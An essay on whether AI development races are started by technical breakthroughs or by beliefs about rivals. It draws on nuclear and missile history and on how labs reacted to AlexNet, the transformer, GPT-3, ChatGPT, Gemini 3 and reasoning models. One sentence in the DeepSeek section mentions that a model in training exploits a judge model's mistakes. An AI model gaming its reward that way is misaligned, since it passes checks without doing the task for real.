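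### Competition as the source of breakthroughs

Suppose a laboratory has a 2 percent chance each month of discovering a certain method. It would need 50 months on average. With three such laboratories working independently, the first success would take about 17 months on average, and if each did enough extra research to double its monthly chance, about 9. Competition therefore makes breakthroughs arrive sooner, and they will tend to come when laboratories are already spending heavily.

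Growing competition can cause both a breakthrough and the spending that follows it. If it did, research should have been increasing before the breakthrough. Even then, the breakthrough could have added to the competition that produced it.

Competition does not always help discovery. A company that fears losing customers next month may prefer a safe improvement to a strange idea that will take two years to test. More laboratories also duplicate more work, since rivals who keep their results secret will repeat each other's failures. The calculation above does not account for this duplication because it treats each laboratory's chance of success as independent.

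If competition and shared knowledge lead to breakthroughs, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton called these cases multiples and described 264 of them, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. He suspected that many discoveries with only one known discoverer were multiples too, because scientists who were close to the same result stopped when someone else published it.

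Independent discoveries of the same thing are good evidence that it did not depend on one person or company. They are weaker evidence that it would have come as soon without its first discoverer, since the discoveries in some of Merton's cases were years apart. Even if two laboratories invent a powerful method in the same month, so that neither was essential to its invention, the method could still start a race between them that might not have happened without it.

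### Two proofs on the same day

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the limits of computation. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. It holds that for some fixed c greater than zero, any method that can always tell whether all the conditions can be met at once needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in OpenAI's algorithm the exponent grows only in proportion to n log log n/√log n, which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n when n is large enough.

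OpenAI and Anthropic may have found their proofs on the same day, as well as announcing them within hours of each other. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic said its model had reached an almost identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI then had three scientists spend ten days making its proof easier to read. The discovery dates matter more here than the publication dates, but they come from the companies themselves.

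Both companies provided versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT (The Standard, 2026). On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the outcome as open, and the reviewers do not appear to have confirmed the result since. Other experts are less cautious. Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and two researchers from outside the companies, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, have posted simpler proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the refutation as established in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

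The same thing happened four weeks later, on 23 November. Anthropic released a proof of a 1970s conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which implies that one calculation on a table of numbers is much harder than another that looks similar. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, although Anthropic's result was somewhat stronger. Three independently built programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

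Two such coincidences in a month suggest that the companies' models had similar mathematical abilities, but they don't show that the companies trained them the same way. Different training methods could produce equally capable models, and the models may have found similar proofs because both had learned from the same mathematical literature.

Groups may also reach similar results at about the same time because one learned of another's progress. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after it learned how he and his colleague Levent Alpöge had been approaching a related one. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation were true, one group would have sped up because of another's progress, though outsiders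 could mistake the two efforts for independent discoveries.

The two companies' similar abilities make it harder to argue that one laboratory's discovery set the pace in late 2026. If OpenAI had never worked on the exponential time hypothesis, Anthropic would apparently have disproved it on the same day. But mathematical proofs are outputs of the models, not new ways of building them. The two companies may have been level because both had earlier adopted the same important innovation, in which case that innovation could still have triggered the race.

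## The case that races start from beliefs about rivals

A laboratory can react only to what it believes about its rivals, so it may speed up in response to an advance that never happened. People who think that beliefs start races argue that a new method matters mainly as a signal that a rival is ahead or is racing, and that a speech, a spy's report or a wrong estimate can create the same belief.

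### Talk of a race

Most of the argument so far has been about countries, particularly the United States and China. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. They accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. But they worried that competition, or even just talk of it, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

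In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable countries to raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but more than 10 percent in an arms race. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

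Wallace's definition, however, is based on how fast spending grows, and AI spending can grow fast even if it is only 0.7 percent of the military budget. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Defense Department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. The $5 billion figure evidently includes more kinds of spending. Scharre's conclusion probably still holds, because Wallace's threshold applies to the whole military budget. If AI is 0.7 percent of that budget and grows by 31 percent, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the budget's overall growth.

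AI companies would easily pass a test of growth alone, since some triple their compute budgets in a year. Wallace's definition also requires that rivalry cause the growth, which is harder to show because it means distinguishing a race from market pressure.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. He noted that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. He worried that officials who talk of an arms race would push other countries to use AI systems they hadn't tested properly. His example of haste was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the example is evidence that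 haste is dangerous, but not that fear of a rival causes it.

### A race with one runner?

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. Much of the rhetoric he criticises is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In one version, the first country to build AGI will dominate the others permanently. Transformer quotes him calling this a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

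*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of the same argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger claims that there is a race come almost entirely from the West, and many of the people who make them would gain from more investment or looser regulation. The existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

China's published plans support this. Its AI+ Initiative, the main statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and Transformer reports that the government is making no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes a strategy of long-term development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds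 that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

However, published plans would not mention a secret programme, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The counterargument, made in an article in Transformer, is that these companies spend far less than American ones. That article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

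The article also cites a report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. If the official was right, Altman was not hurrying because of a Chinese project. But a claim like his could still start a race if other people believed it, for example if officials responded by funding data centres or dropping a safety rule.

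Some of these beliefs about rivals came before the event that people now associate with them. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI. DeepSeek released the model that many Americans called a "Sputnik moment" later, in January 2025.

There is little evidence yet that American talk of a race has made China race. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is how a belief in a race would become self-fulfilling, but the evidence is one person's remark.

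### Fission

The history of the atomic bomb is the strongest evidence that a single discovery can start a race. On 6 January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium breaks into much lighter elements when neutrons strike it. In February Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as nuclear fission. By April a group in Paris had reported that each split releases more neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction.

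Governments heard about the military possibilities within months. Two German chemists wrote to their country's war ministry in April 1939, and the army took control of much of the research that autumn. In the United States, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. In it, Einstein warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union started their own programmes between 1939 and 1942.

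No country would have started a bomb programme without knowing about fission. But that knowledge alone did not produce a large effort, and the first American committee had only $6,000 to spend. The US programme grew large after British scientists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready during the war. By 1944 it was costing 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

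Most of the scientists who had pressed for the American bomb project did so mainly because they feared a German bomb. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans therefore did most of their work on the bomb after Germany had decided not to race for one.

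Late in 1944, a US mission called Alsos was following the Allied armies to look for German atomic research. In Strasbourg, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of that year, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

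The project had other reasons to continue by then, including the war with Japan and, for some officials, possible rivalry with the Soviet Union. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that the project's leaders should have asked at that point what they would gain from winning, because a working bomb was bound to make other countries want one.

The Soviet atomic bomb programme began partly because leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed this in early 1942, concluded that they were working in secret, and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies had also reported on the British work, and Stalin approved a small programme in September. He made it a top priority only after the United States had used two bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

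### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies had little idea how many missiles would follow. In August 1958 they jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

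The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged Americans to think it was building on that scale. US satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and analysts found very few launch sites in them.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so Ellsberg's figure may be lower than what the analysts wrote. Even 25 is a twentieth of the 500 that the analysts had earlier thought possible.

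The army and navy had doubted the missile gap, and officials sidelined their views. The air force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength. As with AI companies that warn about China, the people who warned of the gap stood to gain from doing so, though they may also have believed it.

The United States kept building after it learned the estimate was false, and had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967. The Soviet Union also built quickly and passed that number around 1970. The estimate therefore seems to have helped cause a real race, although it is hard to say how much. The United States had been developing ICBMs since before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

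### Whether a belief needs a technical event

The bomb programmes made sense only if fission was real, but a mistaken estimate of a Soviet lead in missile numbers was enough to drive the missile race.

A defender of the breakthrough view can answer that Americans believed the estimate only because the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik. Fear of a German bomb was similarly credible because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. Even China's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed Washington, came shortly after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players.

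The earlier worked example on breakthroughs supports this answer. Suppose the loss from being beaten is 0.75, and a laboratory believes its rival is working on a method with an effort of 0.67 when the rival is actually ignoring it.

If the method has an 80 percent chance of working, the false belief raises the laboratory's effort from 0.40 to 0.67. If the rival then notices and starts to fear losing as well, its best reply is also 0.67, which makes the belief true. If the method has only a 20 percent chance of working, the same false belief raises effort from 0.10 to 0.17. A technical success can therefore make an existing fear raise effort much more.

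But this gives the innovation a smaller role than the breakthrough view requires. Sputnik made the alarm believable by showing that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket. It didn't determine how large the alarm was, because the estimate of 500 missiles was guesswork.

An AI advance may not have to be real to start a race. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes, points out that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries might spend heavily trying to copy abilities that nobody has. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

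If mistaken beliefs start races, better information might prevent them, but researchers disagree about how much it would help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when countries are unsure what their rivals can do, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because hurried competitors neglect safety. The historical cases give Kreps only limited support, since in both the Americans learned the truth and carried on.

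### Telling belief from technique

A real breakthrough usually changes both what developers can do and what they believe about one another. Cases in which only one changed help separate the two causes.

If laboratories moved staff and chips because of a rumour about a rival, and the rumour later proved wrong, then belief alone was enough to make them speed up. By contrast, if they sped up just as much after a useful method came from a university group that no laboratory regards as a competitor, the method itself would explain most of the change, and there might be no race.

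The direction test can also help. A laboratory that is simply afraid of falling behind might spend more on its existing work, shorten its safety tests or release a model early, rather than move people and chips into the new method. But fear of a rival that has a particular method could produce both patterns, so this evidence would rarely be conclusive on its own.

It would also help to know what a developer did after learning it had been wrong about a rival. A developer that slowed down had probably been racing because of that belief, but one that kept going may also have started for that reason, since the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up both continued after the fears behind them had gone.

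The most useful record would be a laboratory's own estimate of a rival's progress, written before the laboratory decided to speed up. Researchers could then compare the estimate with what the rival had achieved. Historians can make this comparison for the missile gap because the US government eventually declassified its estimates, but AI companies have no similar duty to release their records.

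## What laboratories did after AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The evidence on how laboratories reacted to one another from 2012 to 2025 consists mostly of technical papers, purchase prices, a few internal messages that became public, and later recollections. It is enough to apply the tests of timing, direction, excess and reaction, though rarely all four with equal confidence.

### AlexNet

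From 2010, researchers competed each year to write software that could name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network later called AlexNet. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry.

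AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture to detect simple features and combines them into more complex ones in later layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that such networks dated from the 1980s but had lacked labelled data and computing power. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips made for computer games. A simpler kind of artificial neuron made training several times faster. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step, kept the network from merely memorising its examples.

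The researchers formed a company and auctioned it that December. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which relies on Metz's *Genius Makers*, lists the bidders as Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu. Google won. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* announced the sale on 12 March 2013 but did not state the price. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) reports that it was $44 million.

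AlexNet clearly passes the direction test. The company Google bought had three people and no product, so Google was paying for their knowledge of neural networks. The price also seems high for the time. Google had recently given Hinton's research group $600,000 and paid 73 times as much for the company, although a gift and a purchase are hard to compare.

The timing is less clear, because Google had started its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011 and would have spent something on neural networks anyway. Industry-wide figures don't show how much more it spent because of AlexNet. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reported that large technology companies expanding in AI had spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, roughly four times the 2010 figure. That is average growth of about 32 percent a year, but a comparison of 2010 with 2015 can't show whether growth sped up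 after AlexNet in 2012.

Bidders in any auction react to one another by design, but the contest for researchers continued after this auction ended. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. By then, according to the article, six companies had spent four years in an "arms race for A.I. talent" that was emptying university departments.

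Since AlexNet came from a university, none of the bidders had fallen behind a competitor when the result appeared. They acted because the method worked, and then competed to hire the few people who understood it best. The researchers had published their code for graphics chips, so a company could have copied AlexNet without hiring them. The bidders presumably wanted whatever the researchers would invent next. This is good evidence that a breakthrough can start a race for staff, but weaker evidence that it led companies to develop more capable systems faster in response to each other.

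### The transformer

In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. The older LSTM had to process words one at a time, so a 1,000-word passage took 1,000 sequential steps, however many chips were available.

A transformer compares every word in a passage with every other word. For 1,000 words that is a million comparisons, but none depends on the result of another, and graphics chips are good at doing many identical calculations at once. During training the full text is available, so the network can practise predicting every next word in the passage at the same time, although it still writes new text one word at a time. Google's researchers trained the larger version of their model in three and a half days on eight chips, and it set a record for translating English into German.

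Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the older networks would probably have worked too, with more compute and harder engineering, and that the transformer mostly improved efficiency. But Gundlach and co-authors found that this improvement grows with scale, so the older design might have been too expensive for today's largest models.

Google published the transformer, so rivals could use it immediately. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether the company regretted publishing it, and Dean said no (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*).

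Rivals used the transformer long before they spent much on it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the architecture in 2018. In 2020 it trained GPT-3, then by far the largest neural network, for an estimated $5 million in compute, at a time when Google, Amazon and Microsoft each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year.

The clearest reaction came from Microsoft. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce BERT, a transformer Google published in 2018, because its own computing systems were not ready. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune describes the investment as Microsoft's entry into a "technological arms race" with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

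Scott's email became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google. It is unusually strong evidence because he gave a rival's progress as his reason before Microsoft decided to invest, and he was not writing for investors or the press. But the email came two years after the transformer paper, and Microsoft already had the architecture. Scott was worried about Google's ability to train transformer models at scale. The investment also had an ordinary commercial purpose, since OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud.

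Without the transformer, later language models might have taken much longer to arrive. In that sense it could count as a trigger for a race that began years afterwards, but so could the graphics chip. For about three years, companies with full access to the transformer and plenty of money did not hurry to build large models with it, so something else must have changed before they did.

### GPT-3 and the hundredfold forecast

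OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Like GPT-2, it learned by predicting the next word in text from the internet, but it was 117 times larger. It could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

GPT-3 was a bigger model rather than an innovation. With 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), it showed that making models larger still worked. Even Gwern, who became a leading advocate of scaling, had suspected that the gains were beginning to fade and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

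Andy Jones, who thought GPT-3 had revealed an overhang, argued that within months it would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger. He pointed out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a billion-dollar language model would take 1 percent of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was further from making money.

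Jones's estimates of compute prices made such a project look affordable. Researchers measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days, the work done in a day by hardware that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Jones put the ordinary price of one petaflop/s-day at about $1,000. He put the lowest possible price, using the cheapest chips at full efficiency, at about $25, though he doubted that anyone could get that low. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a run 100 times larger would have cost about $364 million at the ordinary price and $9 million at the lowest.

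The projects did not appear on the schedule Jones expected. Nine months later he called his own post "shrill" and said he regretted not making more specific predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within another 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He said the money existed, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. He had also assumed others would be about as alarmed by GPT-3 as he was, and later concluded that he was an outlier.

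Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. The first model to come near Jones's figure was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI itself released in March 2023. By outside estimates, it used 60 to 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

### Why the companies held back

In 2020 Gwern wrote that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He agreed with Jones that the hardware was available. He thought Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff to build something similar, but that neither believed in scaling the way OpenAI did.

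Google Brain and DeepMind had different reasons. Gwern thought that Google Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term, and was interested in large models mainly when it could use them in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by working out the brain's abilities piece by piece. It would spend heavily to scale up a design that had already solved a hard problem, but with secure funding from Google, it had no reason to gamble on one idea. OpenAI lacked that funding and had fewer staff, so it was betting on a belief that its competitors didn't share.

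Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers at first found GPT-3 disappointing, because it was so expensive and improved only moderately on standard tests. Choi's model, in which a rival's success makes a firm more optimistic about the project, assumes that the firm recognises the success. People who doubted that scaling would lead to intelligence could see GPT-3 as an expensive text generator. Their doubt was about a method rather than a rival, so it does little to support the view that fear of competitors starts races.

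Gwern was judging the companies from outside, and other explanations are possible. He mentions that the pandemic distracted people and that graphics chips were scarce. Companies also had no proven way to earn back the cost of a much larger model.

By May 2022, Google Brain and DeepMind were both prioritising scaling, and several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. Resources did eventually move in the direction Jones predicted. Gwern's 2020 essay asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race over vastly larger systems, and in October 2025 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes". But ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, so what happened by 2025 is weak evidence of what GPT-3 would have caused by itself.

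### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that it had trained further using human feedback, on 30 November 2022. In this method, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores.

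In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's rivals already knew about the method when ChatGPT was released that November. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published an early version together in 2017. In April 2022 Anthropic described an assistant trained this way, and DeepMind described another in September. Google had also had a conversational model, LaMDA, since 2021, but had kept it from the general public.

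In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected teams to work on AI products. Pichai later said that he had not issued a code red himself. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine using OpenAI's technology. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

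The merger ended some of DeepMind's existing research. According to Gwern, Pichai told DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor to ChatGPT, which became Gemini, and this ended its work on Gato, a single network that could play games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Google's willingness to give up this work is strong evidence that it was reacting to ChatGPT.

Google first responded to ChatGPT by reassigning existing staff. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by less than 3 percent in 2023, from $31.5 billion to $32.3 billion. The large increase, to $52.5 billion, came in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. By then Google's customers also wanted more computing power, so the increase may have had little to do with the company's initial alarm about ChatGPT.

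### The method or the demand

Google seems to have been alarmed by public demand for a chatbot rather than by training from human feedback. OpenAI had published its results on that method in early 2022, but the alarm came in December, when it became clear that ordinary people wanted a chatbot. By one widely repeated estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Gwern had predicted in 2022 that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important mistake, and said that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient website would become.

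Google also had much more to lose than when GPT-3 appeared. Most of its revenue came from advertising, much of it shown next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could take away those searches. In terms of the worked example, ChatGPT seems to have raised Google's loss from being beaten more than it changed anyone's opinion of the technology.

Human feedback still played a part, because it helped to create ChatGPT, which revealed the demand. The original GPT-3 was awkward to use and would probably not have attracted the same audience. But Google would probably not have reacted in the same way to another technical paper.

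The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had put ChatGPT together in about two weeks, partly because some of its executives feared that other companies would release chatbots first. If that is right, OpenAI rushed the launch because of products its rivals had not yet released, and the launch then made Google move faster.

It is uncertain how much sooner Google acted because of ChatGPT. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later even without ChatGPT. He had an obvious motive for saying this, since it makes Google look less surprised. But if he was right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward only slightly, and had a larger effect on what Google stopped doing and how it organised its research.

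### OpenAI's own "code red"

Three years later, OpenAI was responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many standard tests. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling OpenAI's staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on AI agents for shopping and health, and on advertising, even though advertising was a likely source of revenue for a company that was losing a lot of money.

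According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Gemini forced OpenAI into the code red. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively Google had "counterpunched". Together, the two episodes come close to the definition of a race, because OpenAI's product made Google reorganise and Google's response eventually made OpenAI change its plans.

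Nothing public suggests that a new method caused the second alarm. Google did not announce one with Gemini 3, and Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, credited improvements to pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data, and to the further training that follows it. Google may have kept an important technique secret, but OpenAI would not have known about it, and Altman could respond only to what he could observe, such as Gemini's test results and popularity. Google had said that the Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

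OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, soon after the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The evidence that OpenAI was reacting is therefore the work it postponed, which the memo explained at the time, rather than the new model.

### The cases compared

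The table includes Gemini 3 for comparison, although it was a model release without a known innovation.

| Case | Timing | Direction | Excess | Reaction | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Auction within months, though Google had already begun | Clearly towards neural networks | High price for three people; total effect unclear | Strong, but mainly over hiring | Breakthrough |
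| Transformer, 2017 | Heavy spending took years | Gradual adoption | Little at first | Microsoft in 2019 | Markets and steady scaling |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Slower than Jones forecast | Towards scaling by 2022 | Far below 100-fold | Weak at first | Markets and steady scaling |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Within weeks | Towards chatbots | Alphabet's spending jumped only in 2024 | Strong | Markets, with some role for beliefs |
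| Gemini 3, 2025 | Within two weeks | Towards improving ChatGPT | Unknown | Strong | Markets |

The "markets" label for the last two cases refers to what first prompted the companies to act. Once alarmed, they also responded to each other, which goes beyond ordinary market pressure.

The later cases depended on the earlier ones. ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, which was a transformer, and AlexNet's success had led much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Demand explains Google's hurry in December 2022 better than any method does, but without the earlier methods OpenAI would have had nothing to sell.

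## What laboratories did after reasoning models appeared

Reasoning training is the closest recent test of whether a new method can start a race. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and six other developers had released reasoning models by the end of February 2025. o1 used a new method, whereas GPT-3 was a bigger model built by known methods. It also came from a company that the other developers were competing with, which AlexNet did not.

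### How reasoning training works

Language models often answer hard questions better if the user asks them to think step by step. Researchers had known this since at least 2022. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of the same trick. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce useful steps.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school math students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved about 12 percent of the problems. o1-preview solved 45 percent, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74 percent. o1's scores rose both when OpenAI trained it for longer and when it let the model write more before answering. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly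 for "competitive advantage". Its rivals therefore learned that the method worked but not exactly how, as in Choi's model.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program then compares maths answers with known solutions and runs code against test cases. The model receives rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. Unlike ChatGPT's training, this method doesn't require people to rank answers. DeepSeek also avoided using a second model as the judge for these questions, because a model in training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes.

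The next step compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, but only 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (the format reward is the same for every answer, so it cancels out). Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far a single update can change the model. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions have to be hard for it but not impossible.

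DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The model also began to write much longer answers without being instructed to. This version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek fixed that in R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning and further training.

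*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, concludes that ordinary models already had substantial potential for reasoning. Unlocking it took hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough compute. This is close to the definition of an overhang, except that the existing stock included trained models as well as chips. Estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that DeepSeek used only about 18 percent of R1's training compute after the first stage of training.

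Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote in a January 2025 essay that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this kind of training was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working very quickly to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions or billions. A laboratory with a good language model could therefore respond to o1 without waiting for a new data centre.

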